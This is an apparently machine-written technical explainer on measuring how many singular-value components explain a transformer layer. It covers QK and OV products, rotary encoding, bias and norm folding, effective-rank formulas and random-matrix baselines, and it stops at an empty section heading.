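# Low-rank decomposition of transformer layers: measuring how many spectral components explain what a layer does

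## What a transformer layer computes and how it splits into spectral components

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It stores most of what it learns in training in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites any matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices, ranked from strongest to weakest. Engineers and interpretability researchers both need to know how many of these terms matter. Engineers shrink models by deleting the weak terms, while interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, hope the strong terms are few enough to study one at a time.

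### From text to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later step adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the picture that most interpretability work now uses, in which each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it by adding the output of another.

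There are two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron, also called feed-forward layers) transform each token's vector separately. One attention layer followed by one MLP layer makes a block, though many papers call the pair a layer. With h for the stream entering a block, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the two steps as

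h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers added. An unembedding matrix turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Where the matrices and the nonlinearities sit

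An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four matrices. Two of them, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, project every token's vector down to a small number of dimensions, often 64 or 128. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of that small dimension, gives a score. A softmax over these scores gives weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O handle the content, so that the head adds

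Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the stream of token i, where xⱼ is the vector of token j and the sum runs over token i and the tokens before it. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of source tokens is separable from what the head moves. The first depends only on the product of the query and key weights (the QK matrix), the second only on the product of the value and output weights (the OV matrix). Both products are d by d, but everything in them passes through 64 or 128 dimensions, which caps the number of components they can have. And if one holds the weights aᵢⱼ fixed, the whole head is linear. The softmax is what makes it nonlinear.

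The MLP layer computes W_out σ(W_in h + b_in) + b_out. W_in expands the vector h, typically to four times as many dimensions, and the function σ then acts on each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) separately. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_out brings the result back to d dimensions. Without σ, the two matrices could be multiplied into a single matrix.

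Modern models apply a milder nonlinearity, layer normalisation, before each layer to rescale the vector to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual way to handle it, which is to treat the vector's standard deviation as a constant. Normalisation then becomes a linear map plus a fixed shift, and its weights can be folded into the next matrix. This is an approximation, because the standard deviation varies from input to input.

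That leaves six main matrices per block, four for attention (with the heads stacked together) and two for the MLP. Some newer designs differ. Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads and adds a third, "gating" matrix to the MLP. DeepSeek-V3 has many alternative MLPs in a block and runs only some of them for each token. In these designs too, the SVD applies only to the learned matrices, which are linear, and not to the nonlinear steps between them.

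### The decomposition

Take a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. The SVD writes it as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length one, live in the input space and are perpendicular to each other. The same holds for the u vectors in the output space. The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … > 0 are the singular values, and r, the rank of the matrix, is at most the smaller of m and n. Each term sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is a spectral component. Its role is easiest to see when W acts on an input x:

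Wx = Σᵢ sᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ.

So each component detects vᵢ by taking its dot product with x, scales the result by sᵢ, and writes that amount of uᵢ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes the attention heads of the image-and-text model CLIP, also interprets these terms as directions a head reads from and writes to. It uses row vectors instead of the column vectors above, so u and v are swapped. This convention is worth checking when comparing papers.

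A component "detects" its input direction only loosely, because it has no threshold. If x points against vᵢ, the component writes a negative amount of uᵢ, and flipping the signs of both vectors leaves the term unchanged. The essay *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares components with MLP neurons, which also have an input direction and an output direction. But a neuron has a nonlinearity between the two, and an MLP layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Spectral components are always perpendicular because SVD requires it. The features a model has learned need not be, and they are not under superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

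### A two-by-two example

The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* decomposes the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It starts with WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The eigenvectors of WᵀW, the directions it only stretches, are the v vectors, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W.

- Along (1, 1) it stretches by 45, so s₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and v₁ = (1, 1)/√2.
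- Along (−1, 1) it stretches by 5, so s₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24 and v₂ = (−1, 1)/√2.

Dividing Wv₁ by s₁ gives u₁ = (1, 3)/√10, and dividing Wv₂ by s₂ gives u₂ = (−3, 1)/√10. The first component, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ, is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The second, s₂u₂v₂ᵀ, has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the two components add up to W.

The squared singular values sum to 50, which is also the sum of the squared entries of W (9 + 16 + 25). This total is the matrix's energy, and the first component has 45/50 of it, or 90 percent. However, the first component may not account for 90 percent of what the layer does.

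| Input | Full output | First component alone | Share of squared output length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 9) | (3, 9) | 0% |
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (1.5, 4.5) | 10% |
| (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | 100% |

How much of a layer's output a set of spectral components explains depends on the input vector. The components' energy share is a property of the weight matrix, so it does not determine how much they explain for any particular input.

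Splitting W_in into components does not split the MLP layer into independent parts, because the components' contributions add up before the nonlinearity but not after it. In the same example, for the input (1, 0), the two components contribute (1.5, 4.5) and (1.5, −0.5), which sum to (3, 4). ReLU leaves that sum unchanged, but applying it to each contribution separately turns the second into (1.5, 0), and the total becomes (3, 4.5).

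### In what sense truncation is "best"

Truncation to rank k keeps the k components with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem is the reason that this is the default way to simplify a matrix. Writing Wₖ for the truncated matrix, it states that no matrix B of rank k or less is closer to W than Wₖ is:

‖W − Wₖ‖ ≤ ‖W − B‖.

Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, proved for tables of test scores that keeping the largest singular values and their singular vectors gives the closest matrix of a given rank. They measured squared distance as the sum of squared differences between entries (the squared Frobenius norm), so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The best approximation is unique unless the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped.

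The theorem also holds when distance is measured by the worst-case error, the largest error over all inputs of length one. Hänni (2023) gives a short proof in *Singular Value Decomposition*. The rank-k truncation Wₖ has a worst-case error of exactly sₖ₊₁. Let B be any other matrix of rank k. The vectors v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span k + 1 dimensions, so B must send some unit vector in that span to zero. W maps every unit vector in the span to a vector of length at least sₖ₊₁, so B's worst-case error is at least as large as that of Wₖ. Leon Mirsky later extended the theorem to every norm that rotations leave unchanged.

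This result is strong, but it doesn't account for which inputs the model actually produces. Eckart and Young define the best approximation with "every element of the given matrix being given equal weight". The Frobenius error is the average squared output error when inputs are equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated across directions. The worst-case error also treats all directions alike, since it is the largest error over all unit input vectors, including any the model never produces.

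Real inputs to a layer are nothing like that. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, a paper on compressing language models, write the error on actual inputs as

‖WX − W′X‖² = tr((W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ),

where W′ is the simplified matrix, the columns of X are the input vectors, C = XXᵀ records how strong the inputs are in each direction, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If C is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Frobenius error and the theorem applies as it stands. If C is anything else, directions that look negligible in the matrix can carry large parts of the output. Suppose that inputs to the two-by-two matrix above are typically ten times longer along v₂ than along v₁. The second component then accounts for 500 of every 545 units of squared output, and the best single component to keep is the one that truncation throws away.

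A small output error does not guarantee a small change in what the model does, because the output then passes through nonlinearities and all the later layers. Abbasi and colleagues argue that output error does not directly capture the effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their estimate of that effect can be positive or negative, so for some components it predicts that deleting them will lower the loss.

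### Measuring what changed

Three measures recur in this literature.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the token that comes next in a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among five tokens, so lower is better.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q by averaging log(p/q) under p, and it is zero only when they are identical. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses it to check that a model with most of its spectral components suppressed still behaves like the original, with the original model's predictions as p and the edited model's as q. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

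Variance explained, or R², is one minus the ratio of an approximation's squared error to the squared deviation of the true outputs from their mean. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for an approximation only as accurate as always giving the mean output, and negative for anything less accurate than that.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and an edit swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. Perplexity on this token is 2 before and after the edit, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 (in natural-log units) because the predicted distribution changed. R² measures the match on only one layer's outputs, so we can't infer from a high value how the remaining error affects later layers.

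*The Truth Is in There*, by Sharma, Ash and Misra, reports the effects of truncating MLP matrices in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Truncation in a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3 to 24.1 percent. Truncating MLP input matrices also made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 5.0. No measure of distance between the original and truncated matrices could have revealed either change.

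### How many components, and for what?

A weight matrix with 1,024 rows and 768 columns, an ordinary size for a small transformer, has up to 768 spectral components. Large models have thousands per matrix. The question is how many components to keep for a given purpose, and how to determine that number.

How many components are enough depends on the purpose. Storing k components takes k(m + n) numbers, while the full matrix takes mn, so truncating this matrix saves memory only if k is 438 or less. An engineer who wants to save memory might be happy with 400 components. For someone who wants to understand the layer, 400 components are hardly an explanation, and even five might not be one if nobody can tell what the five directions represent. For the reasons above, the singular values alone cannot show whether k components are enough. Finding out requires looking at real inputs, or deleting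 components and running the model again.

Any count therefore depends on the matrix, the data, the measure and the tolerance, and it means little unless all four are given. For the two-by-two matrix, keeping only the largest component reproduces the output exactly for inputs along (1, 1). For (1, 0), it loses a tenth of the squared output, so one component is enough only if the tolerance allows that loss. For inputs along (1, −1), it loses the entire output.

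## Choosing which matrix to decompose

A single attention head has six matrices to decompose: its query, key, value and output weights, and the QK and OV products. Their spectral components differ, so the number of components counted for one matrix is a poor guide to the number for another. Engineers who want to store a model in less memory decompose the weight matrices, because those are the ones stored. The products are the better choice for understanding what a head does.

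Four other matrices are candidates. Decomposing a layer's activations, the vectors it produces on real text, gives the directions along which those vectors vary most. A linear map fitted to a nonlinear layer's recorded inputs and outputs shows how much of the layer one matrix can reproduce. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input, describes the layer near one input. The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower task) isolates what that training changed.

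### Why query and key weights belong together

The query and key weights affect a head only through the scores

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

For any invertible matrix M as wide as the head, replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with M⁻ᵀW_Q leaves every score the same, where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse. The product becomes W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K, which equals W_QᵀW_K. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a short lemma. The value and output weights can be changed in the same way, since MW_V and W_O M⁻¹ give the same OV matrix as W_V and W_O.

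The singular values of the separate matrices do change, however. Suppose that a head of width two has

W_Q = diag(10, 0.1) and W_K = diag(0.1, 10),

where diag lists the diagonal entries and all others are zero. Each matrix has 99.99 percent of its energy in one component, so each looks almost exactly rank one. But their product is the identity matrix, which has two equal components. Truncating both matrices to rank one loses only 0.01 percent of the energy of each, and yet the product of the truncated matrices is zero. All scores are then equal, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens.

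Trained heads are unlikely to be this extreme. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) points out that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours some equivalent versions over others. For a given QK matrix, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the singular values of W_Q and W_K are the square roots of those of the QK matrix. In the example the sum is 200.02, while two identity matrices would give the same product with a sum of 4. Even these balanced matrices would be a misleading guide to the product's spectrum. If the QK matrix has singular values 10 and 1, its first component has 99 percent of the energy, but the first component of each balanced factor has only 91 percent.

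Comparisons between heads can go wrong in the same way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticises a study that compared heads by the cosine similarity of their leading singular vectors inside the head, because that similarity changes with the head's basis. The subspaces of the residual stream that a head reads from don't depend on this basis.

### The ceiling set by head width

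GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and heads of width 64, so its 768 by 768 QK and OV matrices can have at most 64 components each. Ahmad and colleagues report a rank of 64 for the QK matrices, and 65 for the OV matrices after adding the biases. These ranks come from the architecture, not from training, because a head with random weights would have the same ranks.

The maximum rank also matters for reporting. Sixteen components are a quarter of the 64 that a QK matrix can have, but dividing by the matrix's width of 768 makes them look like 2 percent.

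W_Q sends the other 704 dimensions to zero. If a token's vector lies entirely in those dimensions, its score with every key is zero (ignoring biases), so it attends to all keys equally (Molina, 2023, *Traveling Words*).

Some architectures add a second limit on the number of components. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 compress each token's 7,168 numbers to 512 before computing keys and values (McCormick, 2025, *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*). The value weights of all the heads in a layer, stacked together, can therefore have at most 512 components.

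### Getting the singular values cheaply

Nobody needs to build the large product to decompose it. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), part of an open-source interpretability library, works with the two factors:

1. Decompose each factor separately, as W_Qᵀ = U₁S₁V₁ᵀ and W_K = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ.
2. Form the small matrix S₁V₁ᵀU₂S₂, which for GPT-2 Small is 64 by 64.
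3. Decompose that. Its singular values are those of the QK matrix, because U₁ and V₂ have perpendicular columns of length one and so don't change any lengths.
4. Multiply its singular vectors by U₁ and V₂ to get directions in the residual stream.

In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream has 16,384 dimensions and each head has 128, so this replaces a matrix of 268 million entries with one of 16,384 entries.

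Swapping the order of multiplication from AB to BA preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the singular values. Elhage and colleagues later reported that their code had made this kind of swap when computing Frobenius norms. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than the original.

### Folding in biases and gains

Many models add a bias vector after each matrix multiplication. To include it in the decomposition, one appends a coordinate that always equals 1 to the input, and appends the bias to the matrix as an extra column. For the QK matrix this turns the score into four terms:

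(W_Q x + b_Q)·(W_K y + b_K) = W_Q x·W_K y + W_Q x·b_K + b_Q·W_K y + b_Q·b_K.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source token y. As Molina notes, they have no effect, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. The third term raises the scores of some source tokens whatever the query is, so it does affect attention. An SVD of the augmented matrix includes all four terms, so it can rank a component highly even if that component hardly affects attention. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about QK components in general: if all tokens have the same value along a component's directions, softmax cancels the component, however large its singular value.

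The augmented QK matrix still passes through 64 dimensions, so it has at most 64 components. The OV matrix gets a 65th component from the layer's output bias, which usually points outside the 64 dimensions the head can write to. Ahmad and colleagues assign an equal share of that bias to each head. The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens has an option that instead moves every head's value bias into the layer's output bias, so the OV matrix again has at most 64 components. This doesn't change the model's behavior, because attention weights sum to one and the value bias therefore always adds the same vector.

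Folding in biases also requires choosing an arbitrary scale. If the constant coordinate were 10 instead of 1 and the biases were divided by 10, the layer would compute the same outputs, but the augmented matrix would have different singular values.

After rescaling a vector, layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. The gains γ and shifts β can be folded into the next layer's weights by replacing the weight matrix W with W diag(γ) and adding Wβ to the bias. Folding can greatly change the number of components counted. If W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix and the gains are 10 and 1, W has two equal components before folding, but afterwards the first has 99 percent of the energy. Both versions are valid, but the original matrix acts on vectors that already include the gains, while the folded matrix acts on vectors without them. Folding makes it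 easier to compare input directions across layers, since each layer has its own gains.

Subtracting the mean is also linear, so one can fold it into W. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips that step. The division by the vector's size remains in both cases, but it scales a layer's entire input from a token by the same factor, so it doesn't change the relative strength of the components for that token.

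### Rotary position encoding and shared keys

Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score for two tokens at distance Δ becomes

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K xⱼ,

where R(Δ) is the combined rotation. The head now has a different QK matrix for each distance, and W_QᵀW_K is only the one for distance zero.

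The effect can be large. Suppose the two coordinates in the earlier example form a rotary pair. At distance zero, the QK matrix is the identity and has two equal components. At a distance where the pair has rotated by a quarter turn, the matrix has singular values of 100 and 0.01, so nearly all of the energy is in one component.

Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to change basis. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that a change of basis preserves the QK matrices at every distance only if it rotates and rescales each pair as a unit. Without rotary encoding, one can replace W_Q and W_K with two factors taken from the SVD of their product, but with it, this replacement generally changes the scores at nonzero distances, even if one keeps every component. It is safer to truncate by removing the unwanted input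 directions from W_Q and W_K and leaving the head's basis unchanged.

The distance-zero matrix misrepresents some heads more than others. Bento splits the score into the distance-zero part and a positional remainder, and measures the remainder's average energy relative to the distance-zero part over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this ratio was low for the strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The distance-zero matrix is probably a reasonable summary of these heads. It could be a poor summary of heads with a high ratio, but the ratio measures only how much position could affect the scores, and the effect on real inputs may be smaller.

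Sanyal and colleagues use the distance-zero matrix for Llama-2-7B anyway. They argue that the rotation happens inside the head, so it cannot add input directions or raise the rank above the head width. That is true, but the rotation can still change how the directions rank by strength, as the quarter turn does. In their experiment, truncating heads in four layers that their method marked as redundant raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating heads in four other layers raised it to 8.11. This supports using the matrix to find layers that tolerate truncation, but it is weaker evidence about the ranking of components within a head. Since their procedure, as they describe it, replaces W_Q and W_K with factors from the SVD, some of the damage may come from the change of basis and not from the missing components.

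Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. Each query head still has its own QK matrix, but truncating the key side for one head affects the others in its group unless each head gets its own copy of the keys. Heads that share keys must also use the same basis for them. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the parameters that can change without affecting the attention scores. By its formulas, a layer with 32 heads of width 128 has 524,288 such parameters in a basic transformer, but only 1,024 with rotary encoding and eight shared key matrices.

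Rotary position embeddings do not affect the OV matrix, because they rotate only queries and keys. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing weights at lower precision, confirms that W_V and W_O can still be rotated together without changing the layer's output, although heads that share a value matrix must share the rotation. W_O and W_V therefore have to be multiplied before decomposition, as in older models, and their product is the same at every distance between tokens.

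### Why MLP matrices stay separate

Because of the nonlinearity between W_in and W_out, the model never applies their product to anything. Suppose an MLP layer has a single input number x and two ReLU neurons, one receiving x and the other −x, and adds their outputs. The layer computes the absolute value of x, but the product W_out W_in is 1 − 1 = 0, so it has no components.

In an attention head, W_V and W_O can be multiplied into a single matrix, as can W_Q and W_K, because nothing nonlinear acts between them. Any rotation applied between W_Q and W_K is linear. An MLP has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so they have to be decomposed separately, W_in for what the layer reads and W_out for what it writes. In GPT-2 Small, each can have up to 768 components, twelve times the maximum for a QK matrix.

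Because an MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, a general rotation of the neurons would change what the layer computes. The separate singular values of W_in and W_out therefore mean more than those of W_Q and W_K. But with ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 changes the singular values of both matrices without changing the layer's output. Gated MLPs such as Llama's allow a similar rescaling between the matrix that bypasses the nonlinearity and W_out.

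### Matching the matrix to the question

| Question | Matrix | Data needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How compactly can one store these weights? | One stored weight matrix | None | For attention, the singular values depend on an arbitrary basis |
| Which tokens does a head attend to? | QK product | None | Softmax ignores some strong components, and rotary encoding changes the matrix with distance |
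| What does a head move between tokens? | OV product | None | When the head attends, and to what |
| What does an MLP layer read or write? | W_in or W_out, separately | None | The nonlinearity between them |
| Along which directions do a layer's outputs vary? | Recorded activations | A sample of text | Directions that vary little but matter later |
| How much of a layer can one linear map reproduce? | Fitted linear map | Recorded inputs and outputs | Nonlinear behaviour, and inputs unlike the sample |
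| How does a layer respond near one input? | Jacobian | That input | Large changes, and other inputs |
| What did fine-tuning change? | New weights minus old weights | None, but both versions of the model | What the model could already do |

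## Counting components from the singular values alone

The quickest way to count the important components of a matrix is to look only at its singular values, without running the model on any text. Several formulas turn the singular values into one number. Researchers often call this number "the rank" whichever formula they used, although the results of two formulas can differ by a factor of hundreds on the same matrix.

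### The formulas, applied to one spectrum

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares are 100, 16, 4, 4, 1 and 1, so its energy is 126.

An energy threshold gives the smallest number k of components that hold a chosen share τ of the energy:

(s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (s₁² + … + sᵣ²) ≥ τ.

The first component holds 79.4 percent of the energy, the first two hold 92.1, the first three 95.2, the first four 98.4 and the first five 99.2. Thresholds of 90, 95 and 99 percent give counts of 2, 3 and 5 components. The closer the threshold τ is to one, the more the count depends on the weakest components, and nothing in the matrix determines which τ to use. Some researchers apply the threshold to the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of their squares, which gives weak components more influence. In the example, reaching 95 percent of that sum takes five components.

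Effective rank uses entropy, so it needs no threshold. One divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, and then computes

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If a matrix has k nonzero singular values and they are all equal, its effective rank is exactly k. In the example, the shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the effective rank is 4.2, or 2.1 if the singular values are squared first. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) uses the raw values, while *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) computes the entropy from the squared ones. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) instead uses the name "effective rank" for a 99 percent energy threshold.

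Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the largest component, here 126/100 = 1.26. It depends heavily on the largest singular value. If that value were 20 instead of 10, the stable rank would fall to 1.07, with the other five components unchanged. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of low-rank pre-training, describes stable rank as robust to noise because it gives negligible singular values little weight. The drawback is that it also gives little weight to a large number of small but useful ones.

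The participation ratio is the square of the total energy divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Here it equals 126²/10,290, or 1.54. It depends mostly on the few strongest components, but less exclusively on the first.

Researchers usually look for a gap or an elbow in a plot of the singular values. In the example, the largest proportional drop is from 10 to 4, after the first component, so the gap suggests a count of 1. The elbow is where the curve flattens. One way to find it is to draw a straight line from the first point to the last and take the point farthest below the line. This is the third point when all six singular values are plotted, but the second when only the first four are.

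| Measure | Formula | Result for 10, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | k with the largest sₖ/sₖ₊₁ | 1 | One large drop |
| Stable rank | Σsᵢ² / s₁² | 1.26 | The largest singular value |
| Participation ratio | (Σsᵢ²)² / Σsᵢ⁴ | 1.54 | The few largest |
| Effective rank, squared values | exp of the entropy of sᵢ²/Σsⱼ² | 2.1 | Strong and middling components |
| Effective rank, raw values | exp of the entropy of sᵢ/Σsⱼ | 4.2 | How many weak components there are |
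| Energy threshold (90, 95, 99%) | Smallest k that reaches the share | 2, 3, 5 | The choice of threshold |

For every matrix, the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank on squared values, which is at most the effective rank on raw values. The four measures are equal when all nonzero singular values are equal, but they can differ greatly when a matrix has one strong component and many weak ones. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and a thousand singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 1.1, a participation ratio of 1.2, and an effective rank of 2.5 on squared values and about 724 on raw values. Reaching 99 percent of the energy takes 891 components.

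A low stable rank therefore does not reliably show that a matrix is easy to truncate. Xu uses a bound that can only show that truncation loses a lot of energy. No component has more energy than the first, so k components hold at most k/(stable rank) of the energy, and truncation to rank k must lose at least 1 − k/(stable rank). This guarantees a large error when the stable rank is much higher than k, but once k reaches the stable rank, the bound drops to zero and guarantees nothing. In the example with the long tail, the bound is zero at rank two, while the actual loss is 9 percent.

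Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change any of the measures in the table, but it can change the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.5, the example has four components, but after halving all the weights it has two.

### What a random matrix would give

Every formula above gives a count even for an untrained layer, whose weights are random. *Q-First* (2026), a paper about running language models more efficiently, therefore compares a trained model with a randomly initialised one of the same shape. It warns that readers could mistake several of the random model's values for structure.

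The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random matrix. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with n at least as large as m, and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then nearly all its singular values lie between

σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m).

For a 768 by 3,072 matrix with σ = 0.02, the usual starting scale in GPT-2, these edges are about 0.55 and 1.66. The largest singular value is only about three times the smallest, so no direction is negligible.

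A square matrix is different, since its lower edge is zero. The law then gives the following values for any large width.

| Measure | Value for a random square matrix, as a share of its width |
|---|---|
| Stable rank | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 50% |
| Effective rank, squared values | 61% |
| Effective rank, raw values | 81% |
| 90% of the energy | 51% |
| 95% of the energy | 61% |
| 99% of the energy | 77% |

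Pure noise also puts 90 percent of the energy in half of the components, so finding this in a layer is not evidence of compression. The noise baseline also changes with the matrix's shape. A random 768 by 3,072 matrix has a stable rank of 341, or 44 percent of its maximum, so a square and a rectangular matrix with the same count may differ in how far they are from random.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* illustrates why the baseline matters. In all layers and projections, the number of components needed for 99 percent of the energy fell from 590–592 to 550–575 by step 30,000 of training. The starting count agrees with the 592 that the law gives for a random matrix of width 768. Training lowered the count by only 3 to 7 percent, so by this measure the attention weights were still close to noise.

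The usual next step is to count the components beyond the edges, called outliers, as candidates for learned structure. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this interpretation by comparing each component's input direction with the main directions along which the layer's real inputs vary. In a feed-forward matrix of the language model BERT, the outliers had cosine similarities above 0.5 with one of these directions. Two random directions in that 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Components between the edges matched the input directions much less closely. This makes it likely that the outliers reflect something the model learned from its data, although it doesn't show what the model uses them for.

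The number of outliers depends on the choice of σ. One reasonable choice is the value at initialisation, which ignores any overall shrinkage during training. The other is the standard deviation of the trained matrix, which Staats and colleagues used because training had strongly shrunk some of Llama's matrices. This second choice can hide outliers. Suppose the 768 by 3,072 matrix above gains one component of strength 30. This nearly doubles the energy, so the estimate of σ rises from 0.020 to 0.028 and the upper edge from 1.66 to 2.32. Any other outlier between 1.66 and 2.32 is then counted as noise.

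Learned structure can also be too weak to produce an outlier. Adding a single learned component to random weights produces a singular value above the upper edge only if the component's strength exceeds σ(mn)^¼, which is 0.78 in this example. Below that strength, the singular values look the same as if nothing had been added.

In 2014 Matan Gavish and David Donoho assumed that a matrix is a low-rank signal plus noise and derived a stricter cutoff, the one that recovers the signal with the smallest average squared error. For a square matrix of width n, this cutoff is (4/√3)σ√n, about 2.31σ√n, while the Marchenko–Pastur edge is at 2σ√n. For the 768 by 3,072 matrix, the cutoff is about 1.95. The cutoff is above the edge because noise distorts the directions of outliers just past the edge so much that keeping them adds more error than it removes.

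Both methods assume the noise entries are independent and have equal variance, and the cutoff also assumes the signal has few components relative to the size of the matrix. Trained weights may violate all of these assumptions. Training updates are correlated across a matrix, and a model that stores thousands of facts in one layer might use thousands of weak components to do it. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) measured the change in each weight matrix in models that learned algorithms, and found the changes were effectively full-rank. With 50 components per matrix, which held about 88 percent of the energy, the models performed at chance. They began to recover only at around 80 to 100 components, so they needed some of the weaker ones. Components beyond the edges are good candidates for learned structure, but components inside them may be learned too.

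### Spectra of trained models

In Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, Staats and colleagues found clear outliers among the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, while those of the attention-output matrices stayed within the random range. In BERT, query matrices also departed further from the law than attention-output matrices did, averaged over all blocks. The feed-forward matrices are less uniform. Pythia's have outliers at both ends of the spectrum, and the smallest singular values matter in some truncation experiments.

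The number of large singular values also varies with depth. In Pythia, the value matrix of block 20 has many more of them than that of block 2. Staats and colleagues suggest this is because blocks near the output receive stronger training signals.

*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) compared eleven GPT-2-style models that differ in size, language and training text. The effective rank, computed from the raw singular values, dropped in the last few layers. The drop was largest in the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention-output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. The total energy of these two matrices rose with depth, so the late layers write more strongly along fewer directions.

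This does not necessarily contradict the finding that attention-output matrices in Pythia and Llama are near-random. Garbers and Oh compared layers within each model rather than with a random baseline, so a matrix could become more concentrated with depth and still be close to random. The models also differ. The safest conclusion is that no matrix type is the most concentrated in every model. *MGAA* (2025), a compression paper, likewise reports that different matrices in the same layer need different numbers of components to keep the same share of energy.

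*Q-First* measured Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. Training had greatly lowered the stable rank of its query, key and value matrices, but capturing 99 percent of the energy still took 918 components. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) also found small stable ranks throughout a transformer. *Metis* (2025), a paper on training with four-bit numbers, goes further, reporting that a few singular values carry most of the energy in GPT-2-style models.

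These results are compatible. In the example spectrum, one component holds most of the energy, but reaching 99 percent takes five of the six. A matrix with a few strong components and a long tail of weak ones would have a low stable rank and a large share of its energy in the leading components, but would still need hundreds of components to reach 99 percent. Whether such a matrix has "a few" components depends on whether the tail matters. In the measurements, accounting for nearly all of a full weight matrix's energy takes hundreds of components, even in small models.

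### Ordinary weight decay

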